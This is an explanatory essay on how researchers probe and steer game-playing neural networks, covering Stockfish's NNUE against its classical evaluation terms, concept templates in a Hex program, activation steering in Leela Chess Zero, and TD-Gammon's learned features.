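AlphaZero differs from Stockfish 8 in its search and training as well as its evaluation, so a mismatch between them could have many causes. Stockfish versions 12 (2020) to 16 (2023) allow a closer comparison because they contain both the old hand-written evaluation and a small neural network, and the same search can use either. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) measures how well the old terms explain the network's scores in version 14.1.

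### One engine with two evaluations

Chess programmers call the hand-written evaluation "classical". For a position s, it is a sum of 13 terms:

f(s) = c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c₁₃(s)

Each term is in hundredths of a pawn, and positive when it favours the side to move. The programmers tuned the rules inside the terms, so every term enters the sum with a weight of 1. Material can reach the thousands, king safety and passed pawns can reach the hundreds, and the other terms are usually smaller.

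The terms are the same as in Stockfish 8, except that a term called winnable replaces the total. Winnable lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage, such as queen against rook. If the other terms add up to +300 and winnable halves the score, it contributes −150. Its value therefore depends on the other terms as well as on the board.

The network is an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a design Yu Nasu created in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each input is 1 if one side's king is on a particular square and another piece of a particular kind is on a particular square, for example "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4", and 0 otherwise. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the network in Stockfish 14 has 45,056 of these inputs for each side (64 king squares × 64 piece squares × 11 kinds of piece), of which at most 32 are 1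 at once.

The first layer has a list of 512 weights for each input and adds up the lists whose inputs are 1. After an ordinary move, the engine only has to subtract the list for the piece's old square and add the list for its new one. Later layers have no such shortcut, so they have to be much smaller, as cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* explains. In Stockfish 14, they have 16 units, 32 units and a single output. The network has eight sets of these layers and chooses one according to the number of pieces on the board. Between layers, it clips the values to between zero and a fixed maximum. A separate path sends a weighted sum of the inputs, much like a table of piece values, directly to the output.

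### Why the developers deleted the old code

The network made Stockfish stronger immediately. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the engine with the network won 24,193 games against the classical version and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The network roughly halved the search speed, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, but its better evaluation more than made up for that.

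The developers kept the classical evaluation unchanged for three years, partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network. They deleted it in July 2023 because this idea "did not materialize" and the code took up about a quarter of the engine, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. Version 16.1 was the first release without it, according to Stockfish's release notes. Just before the deletion, Stockfish used the classical evaluation only when a material advantage had nearly decided the game and speed mattered more than accuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points. This loss measures only the value of that limited use, not how much king safety or mobility matters, because the network kept whatever it had learned about them.

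Some hand-made features have since returned as inputs. Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, wrote that these networks had displaced hand-written evaluations "without the need of human knowledge". In 2026, however, the developers of Stockfish 18 added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat. For Stockfish 19, released that September, they removed the redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. Programmers again choose some of the network's inputs, but training determines how much those inputs count. Because the inputs have changed, results for version 14.1 may not hold for current versions. For example, a probe for threats should now do better on the raw input.

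### How much of the network's score the old terms explain

Pálsson and Björnsson sampled 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. For each position, they computed the 13 classical terms and both evaluations, without search. They then fitted a linear surrogate model to each evaluation.

The surrogate for the classical evaluation had an r² of 0.999, as expected for a score that is the sum of its inputs. For the network, r² was 0.497. The paper treats this as considerable disagreement between the two evaluations. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) instead takes the same figure as evidence that the network contains a substantial amount of knowledge that people can explain. Both readings are reasonable, but 0.497 isn't the fraction of the network's knowledge that is human, partly because positions with a large material advantage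 have scores far from the mean and so affect r² disproportionately.

To divide the credit among the terms, Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values, a method from game theory. They imagined adding the terms to the surrogate one at a time and recorded how much each raised r². The increase depends on the order, since a term adds little if a similar one is already there, so the Shapley value averages over orders:

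φᵢ = average over all orders of [r²(earlier terms and i) − r²(earlier terms)]

Thirteen terms can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the average from a sample. The last column of the table below shows each of the network's values divided by their sum.

| Term | Classical | Network | Network, % of its sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55.0 |
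| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25.0 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7.3 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5.3 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3.1 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 2.5 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens together | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.749 | 100 |

The network's values don't add up correctly. Whatever order the terms are added in, the increases in r² must sum to the r² of the full surrogate, and so must their averages. The classical values sum to 1.000, close to their surrogate's r² of 0.999, but the network's values sum to 0.749, while its surrogate has an r² of 0.497. Rounding could account for less than 0.01 of the gap, and sampling for none of it if every term was scored on the same sampled orders, because the increases within each order sum to the full r². The paper doesn't explain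 the difference, and Pálsson's thesis reprints both figures. Perhaps they came from different sets of positions or different versions of the surrogate.

Until someone recomputes the values, it is safer to compare each term's percentage of the total. Material makes up 55% of what the surrogate explains for the network and 57% for the classical evaluation, so most of the fall from 0.573 to 0.412 reflects a worse overall fit. These percentages give little support to Pálsson and Björnsson's conclusion that the network puts less weight on material, but their separate comparison of piece values gives it some. Measured in pawns, the network's values for the other pieces are slightly below the textbook figures, and the classical evaluation's are slightly above.

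The winnable and passed pawns terms have larger percentages for the network than for the classical evaluation. But if the correct total is 0.497 and every value shrinks in proportion, they fall to 0.124 and 0.036, below their classical values, and would be more important to the network only relative to the other terms. King safety drops whichever total is right. Its percentage is less than a third of the classical one, and proportional shrinking would lower its value from 0.019 to 0.013.

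Shapley values and regression weights can also disagree. Winnable has a larger Shapley value for the network than for the classical evaluation, but a smaller weight in the network's surrogate. This can happen because winnable adjusts the total score, so it likely correlates with other terms. A correlated term can have a high Shapley value because it carries some of the same information as the terms that are left out, even if its weight is small when all 13 are included.

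### Probes on the input and the first hidden layer

Next, Pálsson and Björnsson trained linear probes for eight of the terms, first on the network's input and then on its first hidden layer. They used ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the probe's weights, and five-fold cross-validation.

All eight terms were easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. The score for the winnable term rose more than fourfold, so it must have been below 0.25 on the input. The score for the space term hardly changed. In the hidden layer, material had the highest score, and threats and king safety had the lowest.

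Pálsson and Björnsson take the increases as a sign that the network learns to represent these terms, but a probe on the first layer may also do better because it needs fewer examples. Before clipping, each unit in that layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe on those sums cannot express anything that a linear probe on the input could not. Any improvement must therefore come from either the clipping or the need for fewer examples. The latter is plausible because each probe trained on about 80,000 positions, while the input has tens of thousands of entries, many of which are 1 in only a handful of positions. The network trained on far more positions, and its first layer learned which entries have similar effects, which helps a probe on that layer.

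The score for material also rose in the hidden layer, even though a linear probe on the input should predict material almost perfectly when trained on enough positions. This suggests that a shortage of data explains part of the increase. Retraining the input probes on a million positions would show how much of the increase remains.

The contrast between winnable and space could mean that the network develops the features that matter most. Winnable had the second-largest Shapley value, and space had the smallest of the eight terms probed, but two terms are too few to establish a pattern. In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson tested the idea more directly on Stockfish 15.1 in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. For each of six simple concepts, they deleted every position that showed the concept from the training data and trained a network on the rest. Each of these networks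 then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one.

| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was a control that they expected to be irrelevant, and the loss in strength without it was within the margin of error. Across the six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy on the normal network correlated at 0.69 with the loss in strength. With so few concepts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.96. Probes scored almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the loss in strength was twice as large without the bishop pair as without the knight pair.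 The drop in a neural-network probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training was a better guide to the loss, with a correlation of 0.92. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, one of the usual controls, did not help.

### The case of king safety

King safety did badly on every measure in the 2023 study. It had a small Shapley value for the network and one of the lowest probe scores, and it was among the terms whose weights differed most between the two surrogates. One might conclude from these numbers alone that the network takes little account of king safety.

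Pálsson and Björnsson concluded the opposite after examining by hand positions in which the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to different sides. The network was better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the classical version needs its search to find. The network was trained on scores produced by a search, which would explain why it could recognise such threats without one. The classical evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately.

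In one of Pálsson and Björnsson's examples, White has five pawns to Black's three, and one of White's pawns is two squares from promotion. Black's queen is on a3, close to White's king, with a rook behind it on the same file. The classical evaluation gives Black the advantage, mainly because of king safety. The network gives White a slight advantage, and Pálsson and Björnsson agree with that assessment. The two queens attack each other, so either side can exchange them, which would remove Black's most dangerous attacker.

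One argument is that the network must represent king safety in some form, since otherwise it could not evaluate attacks so well. Because it doesn't follow the engine's formula, it presumably assesses the danger in a better way. A probe may therefore fail because the formula is poor, even though the network represents king safety.

The network's results in play support this argument, because they show that its evaluation is better on average. The examples are weaker evidence, because Pálsson and Björnsson don't report how many positions they examined or how often the network was right. Their filter also favours their conclusion, since a large king-safety term will look exaggerated wherever it has put the classical evaluation on the wrong side. A fair sample would include positions in which the term was large and the attack succeeded. The network could also have evaluated the positions in the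 examples well by detecting particular patterns, such as an available exchange of queens, without any general measure of the king's safety.

### A poor formula or a weak probe

The low probe score could also mean that the probe was too weak to find king safety in the network. The 2024 study shows that this can happen. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a separate network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. It reconstructed positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers had to contain information such as whether White had a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became less accurate at detecting the queen, while probes on the reconstructed position improved or stayed at 100%. A small neural-network probe recovered the information much better.

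Compression is a less likely explanation for the king safety result in the 2023 study. The linear probe used the first hidden layer, which is wide, and it predicted material well from that layer. The severe compression comes after it. In a later version, Stockfish's *nnue architecture* gives the first layer 3,072 units and the next only 15. A more likely problem is that the king safety formula isn't a weighted sum, since Stockfish's code adds up the dangers to the king and then squares the total for the middlegame.

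A stronger probe would not settle the question by itself, because the first layer probably preserves most of the board and a large enough probe could compute the formula from that. Its success would be evidence about the network only if the same probe did much worse on the raw input. As with AlphaZero's composite terms, probing separately for the formula's ingredients (the number of attackers, the missing pawns and the weak squares) would be more informative.

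The best way to distinguish a poor formula from a weak probe is to measure the danger to the king independently of the formula. For example, researchers could have a strong engine play out each position many times and record how often the attack succeeds. Call this rate D and the formula's score F, and suppose their correlation is 0.5. If the network tracks D exactly and contains nothing else about F, a linear probe for F will have an r² of 0.25 and one for D will have an r² of 1. If the probe is too weak for this kind of feature, both probes will have a low r². The positions should all have about the same overall evaluation, since a probe could otherwise predict D by detecting which side is winning.

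Chess engines also allow a test that needs no probe. Pálsson suggests adjusting the classical king-safety term to match the network more closely. Stockfish 14.1 is still available with its classical evaluation, so someone could refit that term, leave the other 12 unchanged and play the new version against the old. A clear gain in strength would show that the original formula was a poor measure of king safety.

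## Tests of whether a game network uses a feature: Hex and Leela Chess Zero

Refitting Stockfish's king-safety term would show how good the old formula was, but not whether the network relies on any measure of king safety. To learn that, researchers have to test the network's behavior. They can build positions that a player can win only by using a particular concept, or change the network's activations and see whether its moves change. Researchers have also applied trained probes to an unfamiliar form of chess, but the result is harder to interpret.

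### Nine templates in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of hexagonal cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two sides of the board. Pieces never move, no game ends in a draw, and with perfect play the first player wins. Players learn templates, which are small patterns with a known outcome. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

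Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for nine templates in a Hex program of AlphaZero's type.

| Group | Templates | What they tell the player |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | The opponent cannot separate these pieces |
| Edge | Edge template | The opponent cannot cut this piece off from the edge |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | Whether a run of moves along the edge will fail or break through |
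| Negative | Dead cells, captured cells | Filling these empty cells is a waste of a move |

The templates came from guides for human players, but older Hex programs use rules to compute similar patterns. One such program, MoHex, combines search with hand-written pattern matching and connection detection, and it plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The AlphaZero-style program, which Jones had trained through self-play, won 92% of its games against MoHex when it moved first. It must have made a mistake in each game it lost, since the first player can always win.

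### Probes on real and scrambled boards

For each template, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. To make a board with the template, they placed it somewhere on an empty grid and added random enemy pieces. Boards without the template had similar numbers of pieces, but with the template's own pieces scattered at random. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of board apart.

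For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, fed the scrambled boards to the network and trained new probes on its activations. The scrambled boards carry the same information but are meaningless as Hex positions. Selectivity is again the difference in accuracy between the original probes and the control probes.

A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well on both versions, because the rearrangement only changes which weight belongs to which cell. An untrained network should also give equal scores on average, because this design has no built-in knowledge of which cells are neighbours. Positive selectivity therefore has to come from training, so this one comparison covers much of what the raw-input and untrained-network controls would test.

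The network may not have learned the template itself, though. Scrambling also destroys everything else that depends on which cells touch, so a network that had learned only the layout of the board could show some selectivity. Lovering and colleagues found that this network does learn the layout. By the 15th of 20 saved checkpoints, the cells with the most similar first-layer weights were nearly always true neighbours. The network began to learn the layout at about the same time as it made its first gains on the templates.

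The boards without a template have a similar problem. Scattering the two pieces of a bridge usually leaves them far apart, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether two friendly pieces are close together. Boards with one piece moved a single cell out of place would be a harder test.

Selectivity was high for templates already connected to the edges of the board, so that using them wins the game, and slightly lower for unconnected ones. Probes detected connected templates best in the last layers and unconnected ones best in the middle layers. Selectivity was low for ladder templates, even though probes detected them easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders, which occur only along the edges, have so few possible arrangements that a probe can detect them on scrambled boards too.

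### Positions with one winning reply

A behavioural test examines only the moves that a program chooses in positions designed to require a particular concept. Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions for each template. To test the bridge, they placed one on the board, connected each end to one of Black's edges, and extended White's chain up to the bridge from both sides. When White fills one cell of the bridge, Black wins by filling the other but loses by playing anywhere else.

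The positions had to be this stark because AlphaZero's training rewards winning, however long it takes. In one position from self-play, the program had three bridges and a certain win, yet it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A test that only checked for the template's move would have counted many such continuations as evidence that the program didn't know the template. When Lovering and colleagues left out White's threatening chain, the program did pass the test less often.

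By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all seven positive templates to win. The negative templates, dead and captured cells, needed a different test because they only identify wrong moves. AlphaZero passed if it avoided filling such a cell while playing the game out against itself. At the end of training it still filled one in 25% of these tests, and probes also detected the negative templates less well than the others. A hand-written program benefits from recognising dead cells because it can leave them out of its search. Filling one doesn't change the result when AlphaZero is already winning, so training does little to teach it the rule.

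### Search first, then the network

The program began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. It started to pass them earlier with search than the network's policy did alone. Probe scores began to improve later still, if learning starts at the first checkpoint where a score is 5% above its baseline. Probe scores and pass rates both levelled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the templates first and the network then learns them, as training moves the policy towards the search's choices.

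The search may not have discovered a template, because it can pass the bridge test without any general concept of a bridge. The right reply ends the game, so a search that tries it finds from the rules alone that it wins. Success by the policy is better evidence about the network, because the policy doesn't look ahead by trying moves. The test results are also hard to compare with the probe results. An untrained policy rarely picks the one correct cell out of dozens, so even a little learning shows up in its score, whereas a probe on an untrained network may already score well above chance and have less room to improve.

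Even the policy's success may have a simpler explanation. In every test of a positive template, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a network that had learned only to interrupt such chains might pass. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that pass rates differed somewhat between templates, and that the program would still have to play the template correctly to interrupt the chain.

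They also point out that they ran no causal test. In particular, they did not check whether the program misplays a template on the boards where the probe fails to recognise it. That would only require running the probes on the forced positions and comparing their errors with the policy's. Matching errors would go some way towards meeting Harding's requirement that a misrepresentation should lead to a mistake, but they would not be conclusive, because some boards may be hard for both the probe and the policy.

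Pálsson and Björnsson provide more direct evidence that a concept affects behaviour by retraining networks without examples of particular concepts. They measured the loss in playing strength and fitted a simple model of piece values to each network. The network trained without one-sided bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without one-sided queen advantages valued the queen at about half a pawn less. By contrast, the network trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight. These results show what the examples contribute to training, but not which activations in the original network carry the concept, since each retrained network is a different network.

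### Probes moved from ordinary chess to Chess960

If a network has learned a concept in a general form, a probe trained on ordinary chess might be expected to work in Chess960 too. Lomasov and colleagues tested this on the 270-million-parameter transformer in which they had found concepts harder to read in deeper layers. That network was trained on Stockfish's evaluations of ordinary games. They used 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts, labelled by players rated above 2200. The table gives the accuracy of their most successful probe, a sparse linear one. For the last column, they trained the probe on both ordinary chess and Chess960 positions.

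| Concept | Ordinary chess, % | Chess960, % | Loss, points | Trained on Chess960, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 6.8 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 8.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 11.2 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 11.1 | 76.5 |

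The paper's abstract gives the drop in accuracy as 10–20% across all methods, but the results table includes smaller ones. Across three kinds of probe and six concepts, the drops range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points and average 7.6. Only four of the 18 exceed 10 points. As a share of the original accuracy, they range from 2% to 15%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. All 18 comparisons show a loss, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the probe, the sample or the network could have caused the loss, and their experiment cannot show which.

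Part of the difficulty is that the concepts are themes from the Strategic Test Suite rather than hand-engineered features that an engine computes, such as Stockfish's terms. According to jomega's *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan first compiled the suite around 2008 to help programmers evaluate how well their engines handled strategy. It has 1,500 positions, 100 for each theme. No rule exists for labeling more, so a probe has to find a direction among 1,024 activations from fewer than 100 examples of each concept. It can easily fit habits of the people who chose the positions, and these would not carry over to a set that other experts selected.

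The suite's labels also describe the best move more than the board. Swaminathan (2010), in *STS (v12.0)*, explains that the solution to a "Center Control" position is to post a piece in the centre, and that pawn moves don't count. The solutions in the chapter on outposts are knight moves, according to swami in *STS (v3.0)*. The transformer's input includes a candidate move, and Lomasov and colleagues recorded the network's activations for the move it chose. So whenever the network finds the intended solution, a probe could get the label partly from the move itself, for example by detecting that a knight is moving. This might also help explain why the probes did best in the early layers, which are closest to the input. A probe on the raw board and move would show how much of the accuracy is possible without the network.

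The sample is small enough to account for some of the individual losses. If accuracy gives equal weight to the 40 positions with a concept and the 200 without it, the standard error at 75% accuracy is nearly 4 points, so sampling alone could move a result by about 7 points in either direction. Training the probe on Chess960 leaves it with even fewer examples. The low scores in the last column may only reflect this shortage, so they don't settle whether the concept is still readable there.

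There is also good evidence that such networks play Chess960 worse than standard chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a 9-million-parameter relative of this transformer has a blitz rating of 2054 on the chess site Lichess but only 1539 at Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar 270-million-parameter network and tested it on the 959 non-standard starting positions. Its moves were legal 96.45% of the time, so it had learned most of the rules in a general form. It chose Stockfish's top move in only 22.7% of positions, compared with 56.3% in its ordinary test set. Part of that gap arises because a starting position offers many good moves, so an exact match is less likely.

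A network that plays worse will choose the intended move less often, which could lower the probe's accuracy even if it represents the concept in the same way. Memorised openings are a less convincing explanation. Swaminathan describes the "Center Control" positions as coming from the early to the late middlegame, so opening knowledge cannot have helped much with the ordinary positions.

In a better experiment, the same experts would choose and label new positions from both ordinary chess games and Chess960. If the probe lost as much accuracy on the new ordinary positions as on the Chess960 ones, the cause would be the choice of positions or their labels rather than the unfamiliar form of chess.

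### Puzzles that Leela solves midway and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek went further by changing a network's activations. They studied a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero without its search. Leela learned through self-play, so label leakage from Stockfish is not a concern.

Sandmann and colleagues first examined which moves each layer favours. Leela's output stage converts the last layer's activations into move probabilities. The researchers switched off the contributions of the later layers and applied the output stage to an earlier layer's activations, a technique called the logit lens. In a tournament between the resulting policies, ratings rose from 609 for the first layer to 1670 for the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

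Sandmann and colleagues also tested the policies on 10,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with a single clearly best line. The full network solved 88.6%. For some of the puzzles it failed, the policy from an earlier layer gave the solution. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them from a larger set, keeping only those in which Leela could solve the rest of the line after the correct first move. In 87.3% of these, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead.

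With so many layers, one will sometimes rank the right move first by luck. To test whether the solutions came from calculation, Sandmann and colleagues cut a single connection that carries information about a later move in the sequence back to the first move. They used puzzles where other evidence indicated look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. The cut removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in the same part of the network. At least some of the forgotten solutions therefore came from working out later moves.

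The training objective doesn't explain the errors either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play that move.

### Measuring what each layer prefers

The quiet replacements suggested that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, but they did not probe for them. They let Stockfish score the position before and after every legal move and asked how the moves that a layer favours would change each term. For a position s, a term c and a layer ℓ, the preference is

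Δc(ℓ) = Σ π(m) × [c(s′) − c(s)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves m, π(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to the move, and s′ is the position after it. All terms are from the point of view of the player to move, so a positive value means that the layer favours moves that improve the term for that player.

Suppose a player has three legal moves. A retreat improves the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, a developing move leaves it unchanged, and a sacrifice lowers it by 50 hundredths. If a layer gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its preference is 12 + 0 − 5 = 7. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its preference is 2 + 0 − 30 = −28.

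On average over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The trend across layers is more informative than the size of any one preference. Many terms are zero in positions without the relevant pieces, and this pulls their averages towards zero by different amounts.

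This trend alone doesn't show that the late layers respond to safety. A move that reduces the opponent's threats may also keep material or avoid complications, and any of these could explain its higher probability.

### Steering against safe moves

To test whether the preference for safety causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that changes it. Write h for a layer's activations and z(m) for the score that the network gives a move before it converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the final policy's preference is the direction that increases it fastest. For the standard conversion, it works out as

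∇Δc = Σ π(m) × [Δc(m) − Δc] × ∇z(m)

where Δc(m) is the change that one move makes to the term, Δc is the average preference, and ∇z(m) is the direction that raises that move's score. The gradient therefore adds up the directions that favour moves with an above-average effect on the term and subtracts those that favour the rest.

Sandmann and colleagues averaged this gradient over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares and scaled it to length 1. This gave one steering vector v for each term and layer. They then added it to the activations of every square:

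h′ = h + αLv

Here L is the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. A negative α makes the network give less priority to improving the term.

The most effective setting used the term for the opponent's threats at layer 13 with α = −0.5, which made Leela put less weight on reducing those threats. Leela then solved 519 of the 10,000 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, from which Sandmann and colleagues had excluded any that appeared among the 10,000.

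Trying many combinations of term, layer and strength makes it easy to find one that works by chance. The separate collection guards against this because it played no part in the choice. Sandmann and colleagues also split the 10,000 puzzles in half 200 times, choosing the best combination on one half and testing it on the other. The average solve rate was 92.3%, almost as high as without the split. The best term was a safety term in every split, and in 180 of the 200 it was again the opponent's threats at layer 13.

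Another possibility is that any disturbance would change a wrong answer. As a control, they steered with 50 random vectors, choosing the strength for each in the same way. The safety terms did much better than the random vectors, although protecting the player's own king mattered only in the last layers. But random vectors are a fairly weak comparison, because most directions in a 768-dimensional space have little to do with the choice of move. Stockfish's other terms are a better comparison, since their steering vectors also come from the gradient of the policy. Many of these also improved the solve rate, but by less than the safety terms did.

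Steering might also work simply by favouring captures and checks. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 terms distinguishes such moves from the alternatives. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with correlations of about 0.4, so move type explains part of the effect. Three of the four safety terms still steered better than this relationship predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The fourth, the player's own king safety, was only slightly above the prediction.

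Besides restoring forgotten solutions, the steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which suggests that it made the network more aggressive in general. Aggression helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices, but it might well weaken Leela in ordinary games. The best evidence that steering weakens a late override comes from steering at layer 2. When Sandmann and colleagues did this, about three quarters of the improvement in the correct move's odds still arose in the final layer. The steering had left the intermediate solutions largely unchanged and mainly stopped the last layer from rejecting them.

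### Use without a known representation

These experiments show that something in Leela's activations pushes it towards moves that Stockfish's terms score as safe, and that this causes many of its errors in sharp positions. This evidence is stronger than the evidence from Hex because the researchers changed the network and observed a change in its moves. It is also stronger than showing only that the preference changed, because a small step along the gradient changes the preference by construction but isn't guaranteed to make the network find the right move.

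The experiments do not show that Leela computes Stockfish's terms. In the formula for the gradient, Stockfish supplies only the weights on the moves, and the network supplies the directions. Any other quantity that the moves changed in the same proportions would produce the same steering vector, and one that they changed in nearly the same proportions would produce a similar vector. For instance, if Leela had learned to avoid complicated positions, and such positions usually contained more enemy threats, steering with the threats term would work even if the network did not count threats.

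The steering vector is also the same for every square and every position, so it can change how much the network favours safe moves overall but cannot mark a particular rook as under attack. Lin and colleagues made a more specific intervention. They switched on the unit for a defended square at h7, and the mating move there became less likely. Sandmann and colleagues describe Stockfish's terms as proxies and expect Leela to have features that do not match them neatly.

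Researchers could train a probe to predict the threats term from layer 13, push the activations along the probe's direction instead of the gradient, and see whether the forgotten solutions return. If they do, this would connect a readable version of the term to the choice of move, though researchers would still need to rule out confounders such as the general sharpness of the position. The probe may well fail to predict the term, since threats were among the terms that McGrath and colleagues found hardest to read from AlphaZero. Even then, Leela could have a preference that Stockfish's threats term describes well, without containing that term in any form that a linear probe can find.

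## Backgammon and Go programs with and without hand-made inputs

Programmers have trained backgammon and Go networks both with and without hand-engineered input features, which allows a different kind of comparison. If a network plays just as well without a feature, programmers did not need to supply it. The network may still have learned to compute the feature, so playing results alone cannot show what it represents.

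### Backgammon with and without expert features

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a single enemy checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built Neurogammon, a neural network that learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro explains that Neurogammon's input combined the number of checkers on each point with a few hand-crafted features for important expert concepts. He gives the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit as examples of features relevant to good play. If nothing is in the way, a single enemy checker can hit a blot six points ahead of it with 17 of the 36 possible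 rolls, but a blot seven points ahead with only 6. Blocked points in between lower these numbers, so no weighted sum of the checkers on each point can reproduce the probability.

His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted each estimate of who would win towards the network's estimate one move later, and the last estimate towards the actual result. The first versions received only the raw board position. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro tested them against Gammontool, a commercial program that beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%.

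| Learned from | Input | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | Raw board | 59.4% |
| Expert games | Raw board and features (Neurogammon) | 65% |
| Self-play | Raw board | 66.2% |
| Self-play | Raw board and Neurogammon's features | 73% |

The self-play network given only the raw board won exactly half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, so self-play had made up for the missing hand-made features. A self-play network that was also given those features beat Neurogammon nearly 60% of the time.

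The rise from 66.2% to 73% may not be due entirely to the features, because the stronger network also had 80 hidden units instead of 40 and trained on over 300,000 games instead of 200,000. Tesauro found that larger networks and longer training both helped. A raw-board network of the same size with the same training would have shown how much the features contributed.

All the numbered versions of TD-Gammon included the hand-made features, so the program that lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games was not the one that had learned from the raw board alone. The network could still depart from expert opinion. For 30 years, experts had played some opening rolls by deliberately leaving a checker exposed in the hope of making a strong point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two back checkers instead, and Tesauro reports that almost all tournament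 players switched.

### The race unit and the attack unit

Tesauro also examined the weights of the best raw-board network and described two of its 40 hidden units. One estimated Black's lead in the race, with negative weights on Black's checkers that grew steadily along the board, a positive weight for Black checkers that had already finished and a negative weight for White checkers that had. The other responded to Black's points in the home board, White's blots and White checkers waiting to re-enter, all of which help a Black attack. Tesauro concluded that the network had apparently solved the old problem of getting programs to discover their own features.

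That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A player's remaining distance in the race is the sum of each checker's distance from the end, so a linear probe could read the lead from the raw board, just as it can read material in chess. Each unit in the network's single hidden layer is a weighted sum of the input passed through a squashing function, so the probability of being hit would have to be spread over several units, and looking at them one at a time could easily miss it. A better test would be to train a probe on all 40 units and compare it with one trained on the raw board.

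Tesauro's later account of training suggests that the networks learned more than weighted sums of features. In the first few thousand games they learned simple rules, such as avoiding blots. Later they learned that a feature's value depends on the rest of the board. For example, holding the 7 point is useful while a player still has other checkers to bring home, but becomes a liability once those are all home.

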